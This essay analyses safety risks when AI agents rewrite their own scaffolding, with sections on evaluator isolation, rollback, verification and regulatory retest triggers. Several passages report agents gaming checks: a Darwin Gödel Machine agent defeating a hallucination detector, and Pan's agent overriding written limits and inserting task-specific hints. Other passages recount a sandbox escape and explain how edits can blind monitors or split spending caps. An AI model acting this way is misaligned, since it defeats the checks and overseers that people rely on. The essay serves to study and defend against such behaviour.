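Other results also suggest that scaffold changes don't always reduce safety. In *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), a safety scaffold that was evolved with GPT-4o-mini cut the attack success rate against a different model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from 32.1% to 0.9%. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents edit their own character files for 48 hours while they used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They then gave one agent's edited file to four models and tried 30 hidden-instruction attacks on each. On each model, between one and six fewer attacks succeeded than before the edits. Nobody had selected those edits for safety, but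 34 of the network's 100 most popular posts discussed safety awareness, so the agents may have become more cautious because of what they read.

EvoSafeHarness is weaker evidence about agents that modify themselves, because the protected agent did not write its scaffold and could not change it. The protection was also uneven. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash managed files, 74.3% of direct attacks still succeeded, down from 94.3%.

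A search for safer scaffolding can also produce rules that are too specific to the tasks used in the search. Li and colleagues had a separate reviewer reject rules that depended on details such as particular file names. Without that reviewer, the scaffolds scored as well or better on the tasks used in the search but lost an average of 19.5 points on new ones.

The search sometimes deleted safeguards too. In one telecom scaffold, it removed a general safety policy that stopped no attack the other checks missed and lowered task success by 10 points. That was reasonable for the tested attacks, but the search would just as readily remove the only protection against an untested one.

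## Which safety checks the agent can edit

The telecom scaffold lost its general safety policy because the search was allowed to edit the text and code that contained it. Li and colleagues' scaffolds cut the average success rate of direct and indirect attacks from 45.6% to 10.0% without changing the models' weights. All of that protection was in the scaffold, so an agent allowed to delete it could bring the rate back to about 45.6% with the same weights.

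Developers also rely on checks such as the evaluator, logs, permission rules, spending limits, human approval and monitoring. Some of these may be in files that the agent can edit, and freezing the weights does not protect those files.

### Inside and outside the agent's reach

Many safety checks start out inside the scaffold. *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF* (Wang and Akella, 2026) lists sandboxing and permissions among the scaffold's parts, and says many of those parts are hard to get right and take a lot of work to audit. According to Arize's *What Is A Self-Improving Harness?*, a self-improving scaffold adjusts limits and stopping conditions, among other things. In *10 Layers of Self-Improving Harness Stack*, what the system edits as it learns includes policies and validators (programs that check the agent's output).

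Whether the agent can edit a check depends on the agent's access rights. If the web shop's scoring script has its own folder, but the agent runs commands under an account that can write to that folder, the agent can edit the script. Adding "do not edit the scoring script" to the prompt doesn't remove that access, so the model can still make the edit if it disregards the instruction. To block the edit, the script can be moved to a machine that the agent can't log in to.

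| Check | Inside the agent's reach if | Outside it if |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | The agent can write to the tests, the scoring script or the file of results | A separate account runs the tests and stores the scores |
| Logs | The scaffold chooses what to record | The operating system and the model provider keep their own records |
| Permission rules | The scaffold compares each command with a list in its own settings | The operating system refuses forbidden actions |
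| Spending limits | The scaffold counts its own tokens and stops itself | The provider cuts off the account |
| Human approval | The scaffold decides when to ask, or writes the summary that the person reads | A separate service holds the action and shows the exact command |
| Monitoring | The monitor reads only the agent's own reports | The monitor also sees independent records of files and connections |

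An agent can weaken a check without editing it if the check depends on code the agent can edit. A monitor on another machine can only raise an alarm about events in the logs it receives. If the agent's code writes those logs, the monitor will miss any events that an edit stops the code from recording. Edits can also weaken spending limits. If the provider stops each helper agent at $10, an edit that splits a job among 20 helpers raises the possible total to $200 without changing the limit.

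An agent with fixed weights W can remove or alter any check in its scaffolding C when it rewrites C to C′. Comparing the weights before and after won't reveal the change. The weights still help indirectly, because a well-trained model may decline to weaken a check it recognises. But the model can also remove a check without realising it, through an edit meant to save tokens or speed up a task.

Vaykhansky and Shaket (2026) argue in *Agent harness engineering* that developers should enforce permissions, sandboxing and policy as infrastructure, even as models take over other work that scaffolds used to do. They also mention a July 2026 incident in which a frontier lab's evaluation agents escaped their sandbox and compromised parts of the production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. So checks outside the scaffold can also fail, but an agent has to break through them because it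 can't simply edit them.

### Two cases of tampering

One of the best-known cases of an agent defeating a check comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in a side experiment meant to make its agents hallucinate less. One agent earned a high score by defeating the check that detected hallucinations, but it still hallucinated. Agents did this more often when they could see the checks. The score suggested success, and Zhang and colleagues recognised the problem by examining what the agent had changed. The archive preserves these changes for every version.

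They also report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents they generated. The two findings are compatible, because a loop that selects on a score will keep a change that defeats a check even if nothing in the system aimed to defeat it. For the same reason, hiding the checks makes tampering less likely but doesn't rule it out.

In *What 1,000+ Harness Experiments Taught Me About Self-Improving Agents* (2026), Henry Pan describes asking one agent to improve a scaffold in which another model attempted tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Pan instructed the agent in writing not to tailor its prompts to particular tasks, and not to change the other model's size, provider or reasoning budget. After two and a half hours, the agent had raised the reasoning setting from "low" to "medium". It had also added code that recognised two of the tasks by their wording and inserted hints, including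 worked-out date ranges for one of them.

Pan noticed the two changes by comparing the old and new files. Pan would not have noticed them from the scores, since both changes could raise them. Pan's rules were only text, so they worked only as far as the model followed them. Keeping the reasoning setting in a file that the agent couldn't write to would have prevented the first change. Testing the agent on new tasks would have exposed the second, because hints about particular files are useless on other tasks.

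The two reports show that tampering can happen with frozen weights and no attacker, but neither gives a rate that would apply to other loops.

### How far readable edits help

If an agent is going to change, there is a good argument for confining the changes to its scaffold. Pan's agent had added about a dozen lines of hints, and a programmer could see what was wrong with them in a minute. If training had put the same hints into the model's weights, Pan would have seen a better score but could not easily have found the hints among the changed weights.

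The argument from reversibility is weaker, because a developer who keeps a copy of the old weights can also restore them. The scaffold's advantage is that a developer can undo one change at a time. Pan could delete the hints and keep every other edit, whereas nobody can yet reliably remove a single lesson from a model's weights. Removing one edit works only if later edits don't depend on it.

Someone also has to read the edits. ELITE, the system that selects without task scores, attempts about 16 modifications an hour. If each took ten minutes to read, a reviewer would need 160 minutes for an hour of its work. Reading only the versions that replaced their parents would be manageable, since the run described earlier produced roughly one an hour, but each combines several changes.

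Edits that are harmless on their own can also do damage together. Suppose the shop's agent starts loading only the first 50 lines of its instruction file to save tokens. Three weeks later, it adds a list of common test failures at the top of that file, which pushes "ask before deleting anything" down to line 60. The agent no longer sees that instruction, but a reviewer comparing versions of the file would see only a useful list of test failures. A hundred edits form 4,950 pairs, which is too many to check by hand.

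Failures of this kind are fairly common in ordinary performance. *A primer on self-improving agent harnesses* warns that a prompt change that fixes one unusual case can silently break tool use in another. *Harness Self-Evolution* summarises work by Lin and colleagues in which a large share of automated scaffold updates made agents worse when nobody explicitly checked that they helped. Ke and colleagues saw agents lose earlier skills just because they had gained more tools. If developers miss edits that lower the score they are watching, they will probably also miss some that weaken a safety habit they aren't measuring.

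Memory is the hardest part to review. An agent that writes 40 lines of notes a day has 14,600 after a year, and few developers would read them. Reading them might not help. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, a sharp fall in refusals accompanied bug-fixing notes that would have looked like ordinary programming advice. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could also make an agent's code too complex to interpret.

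Being able to read an agent's changes is a safeguard in a loop like Self-Harness, which makes a few small edits to declared settings. It offers much less protection when an agent rewrites whole programs or accumulates notes for months.

### Keeping the evaluator out of the loop

*Recursive Self-Improvement* says that today's improvement loops work best when the evaluator stays fixed, because the agent then has "a ruler it doesn't control". The agent can edit its prompts, tools and code, but it can't change how its success is measured.

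*Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver* (Kenny, 2026) describes a practical arrangement in which an agent has less authority over a file the more that file influences the score. The agent may change ordinary program code freely. For files that cross an agreed boundary, it may collect evidence and propose a change, but a person decides whether to make it. The agent may not change the approved test requests, starting data, existing tests or scoring rules.

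The agent may add a test for a failure it has observed, but it may not weaken an existing test or lower a pass mark. It also may not change part of the product and the measure of that part in the same round, because it would then be judging its own change by a measure it had also changed.

If access rights enforce these rules, a rising score can't come from an easier test. The design assumes that the tests cover what matters, and Kenny acknowledges that they protect only what the developers already know. Letting the agent add tests is also risky. If the shop's agent added a test requiring it to finish every job without asking questions, the loop would reject any later edit that restored the question about deleting files.

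A fixed evaluator also has a cost. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *who evaluates the evaluator*, found that long searches stalled once every candidate did about equally well on the test. Their Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluator improve too, but only at set points:

1. The system freezes the current evaluator, and agents modify themselves and collect scores from it.
2. At a checkpoint, the system tests the evaluator and its challengers on an "anchor", a fixed set of real examples with known answers.
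3. It ranks them by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, and ties go to the current evaluator.
4. If a challenger wins, the system deletes every score that the old evaluator gave, and agents earn new ones.
5. The gap before the next checkpoint doubles, which limits the cost of repeated scoring.

The cautious estimate is the low end of a confidence interval. Suppose the current evaluator is right on 160 of 200 examples (80%) and a challenger on 9 of 10 (90%). By one common formula, the low end of the 95% interval is about 74% for the current evaluator and 60% for the challenger, so the current evaluator stays despite its lower raw accuracy.

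In one experiment, agents wrote research papers for a panel of four automated reviewers. The panel accepted 21.8% of the papers from an agent that had evolved against a fixed evaluator, and 38.8% of those from one that had evolved with a changing evaluator and a similar budget. The improvement on mathematical proofs was much smaller and required longer searches.

This design guarantees a stable target between checkpoints and makes it unlikely that a judge that performs worse on the anchor will replace a better one. It assumes that the agent cannot alter the anchor or the replacement procedure. The anchor must also contain examples of what the developer cares about, and Iacob and colleagues say that the anchor limits the evaluation to what those examples can measure.

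Agents and evaluators in this system also share a lot of code. In the coding experiments, nine in ten accepted edits changed code that both the coder and its reviewer used. Iacob and colleagues say this saves effort, since one good edit improves both, but it's a drawback for oversight because a bad edit could give the agent a fault and also keep the reviewer from detecting it.

The reviewers were also biased, accepting AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones. The researchers countered this by rewarding each new reviewer for catching the AI-written papers that its predecessor had accepted. This required knowing which papers were AI-written, and a developer who doesn't suspect a particular bias has no such labels.

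### Tests that the loop never uses

Pan's gate for accepting edits went through several versions. The first accepted any scaffold that solved more tasks in total than the current one. This would allow an edit that let the scaffold solve two new tasks but broke one it could already solve, so Pan changed the rule to reject any edit that broke a solved task. In one series of experiments, this rule rejected 217 candidates.

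Pan suspected that noise explained some of those rejections, and a short calculation supports this. Suppose the current scaffold solved ten tasks, and its real chance of solving each is 90%. After an edit with no effect, it would solve all ten again with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the gate would reject the edit about 65% of the time. Repeating each task several times reduces this problem but takes more compute.

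Useless edits can also pass by luck. If each has a 5% chance of passing, a loop that tries 100 of them will accept about five. The tests used to select edits therefore can't also provide a fair estimate of the final agent's performance. To get a fair estimate, the developer needs another set of held-out tasks, stored where the agent can't read them and used only after the search ends.

With 200 such tasks and a success rate near 50%, the measured rate will usually be within about seven percentage points of the true one. This assumes that future tasks resemble the test tasks and that nobody changes the scaffold after seeing the result. If the developer does change it, those tasks have helped to choose the scaffold, and the next estimate needs new ones. Held-out coding tasks would also have exposed the hints Pan's agent wrote, but they wouldn't reveal that an agent had stopped asking for permission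 unless some tasks required it to ask.

According to the primer, HarnessX uses a critic model to check each proposed edit for reward hacking, then uses ordinary code to reject edits that make performance worse than before. The critic might recognise a hint that names a benchmark file, which a test score wouldn't show. But the critic is also a language model and can make mistakes, and its review is independent only if the agent can't edit the critic's instructions.

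### Numbered releases and rollback

A developer can also separate writing an edit from putting it into use. The shop's agent would save its proposed changes in a copy of the scaffold. A release program, running under an account that the agent can't use, would test the copy, give it a version number and install it as read-only files. The agent would use the old version until the new one was installed, and the release program would keep the old version so that it could be restored.

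The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive records the full lineage of code changes and evaluations, and it lets researchers roll changes back. Its agents ran in sandboxes with time limits and little network access, and the researchers didn't use them for real software development.

*Auto Agentic Harness Engineering* describes a system that makes bad edits easier to find. Each edit comes with a prediction of which tasks it will fix and which it might break. In the next round, the system compares the prediction with the results, keeps the files that helped and restores the old versions of those that didn't. A failed prediction gives a reviewer a reason to look closely at an edit even if the total score went up. Failed predictions may be common, since edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs fixed the failures that prompted them no more often than chance.

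Numbered releases let the developer see which scaffold produced a given action and restore an earlier one, provided each release includes everything that affects the agent's behaviour. Memory is the part usually left out. An agent has to write notes while it works, so they can't all be read-only. The developer could save a dated copy of the notes with each release, or let new notes expire unless someone approves them, though some useful lessons would then be lost.

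Rollback also requires someone to notice the fault, and it can't undo what the agent has already done to customers' orders. It works best for agents whose mistakes show up quickly. Arize notes that very few teams fully automate scaffold improvement, so on most teams a person still decides whether to release a proposed edit.

### Proving that an edit follows the rules

A test samples an edit's behaviour in some situations, while a proof can cover all of them. Wang and Akella's system, ext, applies proofs to scaffold edits using an idea from operating systems. eBPF lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of an operating system, where a faulty program could do great damage. *Harnessing the eBPF Verifier* (Trail of Bits, 2023) explains that the kernel checks each program when a user tries to load it and rejects any that fail its safety checks.

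In ext, an agent writes policies for its own execution, and a verifier must prove that each policy satisfies specified rules before it is loaded. Mainstream coding agents use settings that their developers chose in advance, such as when to replace a long conversation with a summary. Wang and Akella argue that the agent often knows more about the task and could choose better settings. In their demonstration, Claude Opus 5.5 had to build a social-network server with a context limit of 100,000 tokens, and whether it finished depended on when the conversation was summarized. They ran each setup only once, so the demonstration illustrates the idea but doesn't measure the benefit.

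For the shop's agent, the rules might require a summary policy to finish within a fixed number of steps, open no network connections, and copy the owner's instructions word for word into every summary. If the policy were written in a sufficiently restricted programming language, a verifier could prove that it follows these rules without knowing the next task. The owner's instruction "Ask before deleting anything" would then stay in every summary.

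The verifier in ext only has to prove that a policy stays within the rules. This is a much weaker requirement than the proof of benefit that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs, which Zhang and colleagues consider impossible in practice. A policy can therefore pass and still be useless. It can also cause harm that the rules don't mention, for example by dropping every warning about a customer's allergies from the summaries.

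Permissions lend themselves to the same treatment. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, argues that reviewing permission changes breaks down at the scale at which agents work, and describes translating the policies of OpenShell, an NVIDIA project, into formal logic. A solver, a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true, can then compare a proposed policy with a fixed limit. It looks for an action r such that

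allowed_new(r) and not allowed_limit(r).

Suppose the limit lets the shop's agent write only to its code folder. If the agent requests write access to a folder of tests inside it, the solver finds no forbidden action that the request would allow, so the change is safe to approve automatically. If the agent requests write access to the whole disk, the solver returns an example of a forbidden action, such as overwriting the customer database. A person can then review that example instead of the full list of permissions.

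Both kinds of proof assume that the verifier is correct and that the agent cannot edit the verifier or the rules. They also assume that every relevant action is checked against the policy. Suppose the rules cover only tool calls, and the shop's agent has permission to run scripts. The solver could prove that no tool call can overwrite the customer database, while a script the agent saved last week overwrites it directly. Enforcing the same policy in the operating system would block the script, provided the agent's account cannot change the policy there.

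## Safety rules triggered by training, and audits of the scaffold

Even if a program checks every edit, someone still has to decide when to test the whole agent again. Most formal safety rules for AI require developers to assess a model before release and again after further training. These rules may not prompt anyone to repeat the tests when an agent rewrites its scaffold C but its weights W stay fixed. However, some rules also require assessments on a regular schedule, and a few mention tools or agents.

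### What prompts a new assessment at three companies

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks. Version 3.4 dates from July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December.

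A scaffold change doesn't trigger a report by itself. But the regular reports are scheduled by date rather than by training, so each one can take better scaffolds into account. The delay is still a problem, because an agent that installed one new version an hour, roughly the pace of ELITE, would go through about 4,400 versions in six months. The rule on separate analyses may not help, because it depends on how a model compares with others that Anthropic has analysed. A model that has already been analysed could become more dangerous in a new scaffold without clearly meeting the rule's condition.

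Some of Anthropic's commitments cover more than the weights. The company promises to keep its safeguards as the last report described them, or to track and report notable changes. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the monitoring and sandboxes used inside the company, but its main claims are about models, such as that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give a different trigger for Anthropic: a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements after training. That rule dates from October 2024 and is no longer in force. Their criticism applies better to Google DeepMind. They report that the April 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Framework ties assessment to the end of a post-training run, and a self-modifying agent never needs such a run.

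OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, has a clause that could apply to a new scaffold around an old model. It covers any agentic system, including significant ones used only inside the company, that represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". OpenAI judges what counts as substantial, and the increase is measured against the best systems available. If the web shop's agent went from fixing 30% of its bugs to 55% while other agents already fixed 90%, the clause wouldn't apply.

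Google DeepMind tests its models with scaffolding and extra computation to estimate what people will probably build with them, and OpenAI tests with "the best presently-available scaffolds". Testing this way gives some protection against later edits to an agent's scaffold. If a model solves 60% of a set of dangerous tasks in the developer's test scaffold, and a customer's agent built on that model solves 40%, the agent can improve by 20 percentage points before it exceeds what the developer assessed.

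The protection depends on how good the test scaffold was. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. OpenAI calls any single round of testing "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may later do.

A developer could also leave a safety margin for future improvements. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer, but the company dropped the figure in 2024 because it thought the science was too immature to determine the right size. Davidson and colleagues' estimates suggest that one good scaffold might have used up most of that buffer.

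### Compute thresholds in law

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company policies like these were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The laws rely more on training compute than the policies do.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a rule of thumb for companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model. Such a company becomes a provider with its own legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Rewriting a scaffold uses no training compute, so it can't cross the threshold however much it changes the agent. Even if regulators counted the compute used to run the model, an agent using a model with 100 billion weights would have to process about 50 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations.

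The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to covering scaffolds. Signatories of its safety chapter agree to update their report on a model when they have reason to believe its conclusions no longer hold. The Code's examples of such reasons include further training and access to additional tools. Signatories also agree to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. But these duties fall on the company that provides the model, which may never see the tools a customer's agent has written.

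The AI Act itself has another test for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A substantial modification of the whole system can require a new assessment, even if the weights stay the same. Changes that the provider planned for and assessed in advance don't count as substantial. A provider could use this exemption for a few declared settings, but it would struggle to describe a year of an agent's edits in advance.

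SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer, and the RAISE Act uses the same figure. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also regularly send California summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, whether or not they have released or modified a model.

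Training compute is a reasonable way to decide which companies a law should cover, because large training runs are expensive and fairly easy to count. It is much less useful for deciding when an agent needs another test. The small fine-tuning run from an earlier section used 8 × 10¹⁴ operations, and the Californian threshold is about 125 billion times higher. Saving a tool adds no training compute.

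### A limit on perplexity

A rule could also limit a model's measured ability instead of the compute that went into training it. One possible measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i),

where p_i is the probability that the model gave to token i before seeing it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2.

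These probabilities depend only on W when the text is fixed, so the shop's agent could save a hundred tools without changing its model's perplexity. In the SIA experiment, scaffold edits more than tripled gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on criminal charges without changing the model's perplexity on any given text.

Perplexity can also fail to reflect improvements in the model itself. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity could push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

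The same objection applies to scaffolds. A company that had reached the limit could still improve its agents by rewriting the software around the model, and the limit would give it a stronger reason to do so. Perplexity might still be useful for deciding when a new model needs a full assessment, as long as other rules cover what people later build around it.

### What a scaffold audit would record

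Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues recommend auditing the scaffold as well as the weights, so the audit has to start with a list of what the scaffold contains.

Inspect, an open framework for testing AI systems from the UK's AI Security Institute, provides some of the necessary software. Researchers declare an agent's tools, steps and sandbox in files that they can compare and version. But these files describe the scaffold at the start of a test, and it may have changed by the end because Inspect's built-in agent can write and run its own code while it runs. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that the task definition has no place to record whether the agent's reach grew during the task.

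For an agent that keeps its edits, a fuller record would include at least the following.

| Part of the agent | What to record |
|---|---|
| Models | The exact version of every model the scaffold can call |
| Prompts and memory | Dated copies, and which notes the scaffold actually loads |
| Tools | The source code, and whether the model or another program starts them |
| Workflow | The order of calls, the number of helper agents and the limits on spending |
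| Permissions | Which files, accounts and websites the agent can reach |
| Edits | Who or what made each one, when, and which tests it passed |

A program that the agent can't change has to keep this record, or one of the agent's edits could leave something out. The agent's memory may contain customers' data, so an outside auditor might have to run tests on the developer's machines instead of taking a copy.

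### Which changes should prompt a retest

The number of changed lines is a poor measure of an edit's effect. Pan's agent raised another model's reasoning setting by changing one word, while reformatting a file can alter thousands of lines and have no effect.

There is no agreed alternative. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, people broadly agree that self-improving AI is a security risk, but not on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. The Institute, a US non-profit, launched the project with an initial grant of $875,000 to find thresholds that developers and governments can act on. In the first article of the series, *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations need stronger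 safeguards. Configurations are a better unit than models here because two agents with the same W can differ greatly in what they can do.

Anthropic's results-based threshold for self-improvement is met if the company's models could replace all of its research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. If computing power and better methods together normally produced a ninefold gain each year, doubling the speed would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain. An advantage of measuring progress directly is that gains from scaffolds count as much as gains from training. But Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define precisely, and because it concerns AI progress as a whole, a developer can't use it to decide when to retest one agent.

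For a single agent, it is more practical to ask whether an edit could extend the agent's reach. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect new tools and new ways of dividing up tasks to do this. A developer could sort edits by whether they might extend the agent's reach, and add a stricter category for edits to permissions and safety checks.

| Edit | Test before use |
|---|---|
| New wording or notes, with the same tools and permissions | A short safety check |
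| A saved tool, a new helper agent or a changed workflow | The capability and safety tests it might affect |
| Another model, wider permissions or a change to a safety check | The full assessment |

Even the first row needs a safety check that includes harmful requests. The coding notes in Shao and colleagues' experiment would belong in that row, and the agent's refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points when it had them. The second row will produce many false alarms, because most saved tools probably don't make an agent much more capable.

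Developers should also compare each new version with the last fully assessed one. If they compare it only with the version just before it, 30 edits that each lower the refusal rate by one percentage point could take the rate from 99% to 69% without any single drop looking serious.

### An experiment with one model and four scaffolds

Whether saved tools deserve a category of their own is an empirical question. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have designed an experiment that could help to answer it, but they haven't run it. It would use one fixed model, one fixed set of tasks and four scaffolds:

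- **S0:** the agent has no tools.
- **S1:** it can run tests.
- **S2:** it can also search for and retrieve code.
- **S3:** it can also write tools during a run and keep them for later rounds.

Every round would go ahead even after the agent had solved the task, unlike in their earlier experiment on software bugs.

For each scaffold, the researchers would measure the average gain per round and the share of tasks solved in at least one of k attempts (pass@k). If an agent solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With ten attempts, that chance is about 40% when p is 5% and 89% when p is 20%.

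They predict that gains will shrink and pass@k will level off within each of the first three scaffolds, but that pass@k will level off at a higher point when a scaffold extends what the agent can reach. The plateau should rise during a run only in S3, because only its agent can add tools mid-run.

Two results would count against them. First, pass@k could be the same for all four scaffolds. That would mean these scaffolds don't extend the agent's reach, and an auditor who looked only at the model would have missed nothing. Second, gains could shrink in every scaffold just as they do when people edit code, regardless of what the agent could reach. The usual diminishing returns from editing would then be enough to explain the data.

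The first result seems unlikely for tasks that need a missing tool, because web access helped so much in Evo-Bench. The second is more plausible. It would weaken their account of why agents level off, but a tool that makes a dangerous task possible matters for safety even if later gains are small.

Pass@k can't show for certain that a task used to be out of reach. If a tool raises the chance of success per attempt from 0.1% to 10%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts goes from about 1% to 65%. That would look like a new ability, although the agent could occasionally have solved the task before. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept that the measure is only an approximation. For someone assessing danger, it matters little whether the tool gave the agent a new ability or made an existing one more reliable.

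The experiment wouldn't be especially large. It would take 2,200 runs (four scaffolds, 55 tasks and ten attempts at each task), compared with 1,650 in the experiment the researchers completed. But 55 tasks may be too few to detect small effects. When the researchers compared kinds of feedback, their test had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the size they saw. A reliable test would have needed seven to nine times as many tasks.

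Using more than one model would also help, because a null result with one might not hold for another. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite work by Xue and Yang in which letting a model design its own improvement process beat more structured methods with a strong model but lost to them with a medium one. S3 keeps tools only for later rounds of the same run, whereas a deployed agent may keep them for months.

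### A tool library added after the assessment

Suppose the web shop's developer assessed its agent in March, when the agent deleted its scripts after every job. In April, the agent starts saving them to a folder that it loads in later runs. By June, the folder contains 40 tools, including one that logs in to suppliers' websites and one that unpacks archives. The model and the agent's permissions are the same as in March.

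| Rule | Effect of the tool library |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | None at once, though the next regular report could consider such agents |
| Google DeepMind's framework | None until the next post-training run |
| OpenAI's framework | A new assessment if OpenAI sees a substantial increase in frontier capability |
| EU guideline on modifiers | None, because nobody has trained anything |
| EU Code of Practice | An updated report, if the provider learns of the tools and they undermine its conclusions |
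| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No new release report, because the model is neither new nor modified |
| Perplexity limit | None |
| Scaffold audit | A retest when the agent saves its first tool |

Most of these rules reasonably leave out a shop, because they are aimed at catastrophic risks and at the companies that build the most capable models. The gap matters more if one of those companies uses the agent for its own research. OpenAI's clause explicitly includes internal agents, and Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Even then, an agent could build its library months before the next report.

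An auditor of the scaffold would first run the agent with and without the folder, using the same model, on the tasks from March and some new ones. Several attempts at each task would show whether the tools make hard tasks feasible or only save time. The auditor would then repeat the tests with harmful requests, with the library loaded. Testing with an empty folder wouldn't be enough, because agents can reuse unsafe procedures they have saved.

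The auditor also has to test the tools directly, because the model doesn't reread their code each time it uses them. The auditor could, for example, give the unpacking tool an archive that tries to write outside its own folder. The tools also need to be tested together, because a combination can be unsafe even if neither tool would look alarming in a review of its own code. If the login tool can download a supplier's file and pass it to the unpacking tool, a stranger who takes over the supplier's account may be able to put files on the shop's computers. Finally, the auditor would check that deleting something still requires the owner's approval when a saved tool, rather than the model, issues the command.

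If the results are acceptable, this version becomes the baseline for later comparisons. Otherwise the developer can remove the tools that failed and keep the rest.

### The cost of retesting

Developers can't fully reassess an agent after every edit, because some agents make several edits an hour and a full assessment can take weeks. Anthropic had trouble even with a three-month schedule. It completed one round of evaluations three days late, and found that frequent testing took time its teams could have spent improving the tests. In 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Requiring a full assessment for each edit would probably produce many bad assessments.

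Detecting small changes takes many test runs, which makes the problem worse. The table shows how many independent runs each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Change in success rate | Runs per version | Cost of testing two versions at $1 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 90 | $180 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 | $770 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 | $3,120 |

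At an assumed $1 a run, detecting a five-point gain would cost almost 400 times the $8 it cost to produce a new agent with ELITE. Building the tests also takes work. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran their scoring software on 50 fixes they knew were correct, it rejected 23. An auditor using such a test could easily mistake a fault in the scorer for a change in the agent.

Large losses of safety take far fewer tests to find. Suppose an agent normally refuses 99.4% of harmful requests, as Shao and colleagues' coding agent did before it had any notes. A developer could try 20 such requests on every new version and hold back any version that fails to refuse two or more. If the refusal rate had dropped to 54.4%, this check would miss the drop less than once in a thousand times. A version whose refusal rate hadn't changed would fail the check about 0.6% of the time, or roughly once a week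 for an agent that installs a version every hour.

This check takes only 20 model calls and would have caught the largest drop in refusals described earlier. It wouldn't catch a small decline, a danger that appears only in long tasks, or a faulty tool that none of the 20 requests uses. For those, the developer needs the larger tests, and can make them practical by installing edits in batches. If the shop's agent collects its changes and the developer releases them once a month, the developer has 12 versions a year to test thoroughly instead of almost 9,000. The shop then waits up to a month for each improvement, though an urgent fix can go out sooner by itself, with tests for whatever it changes.
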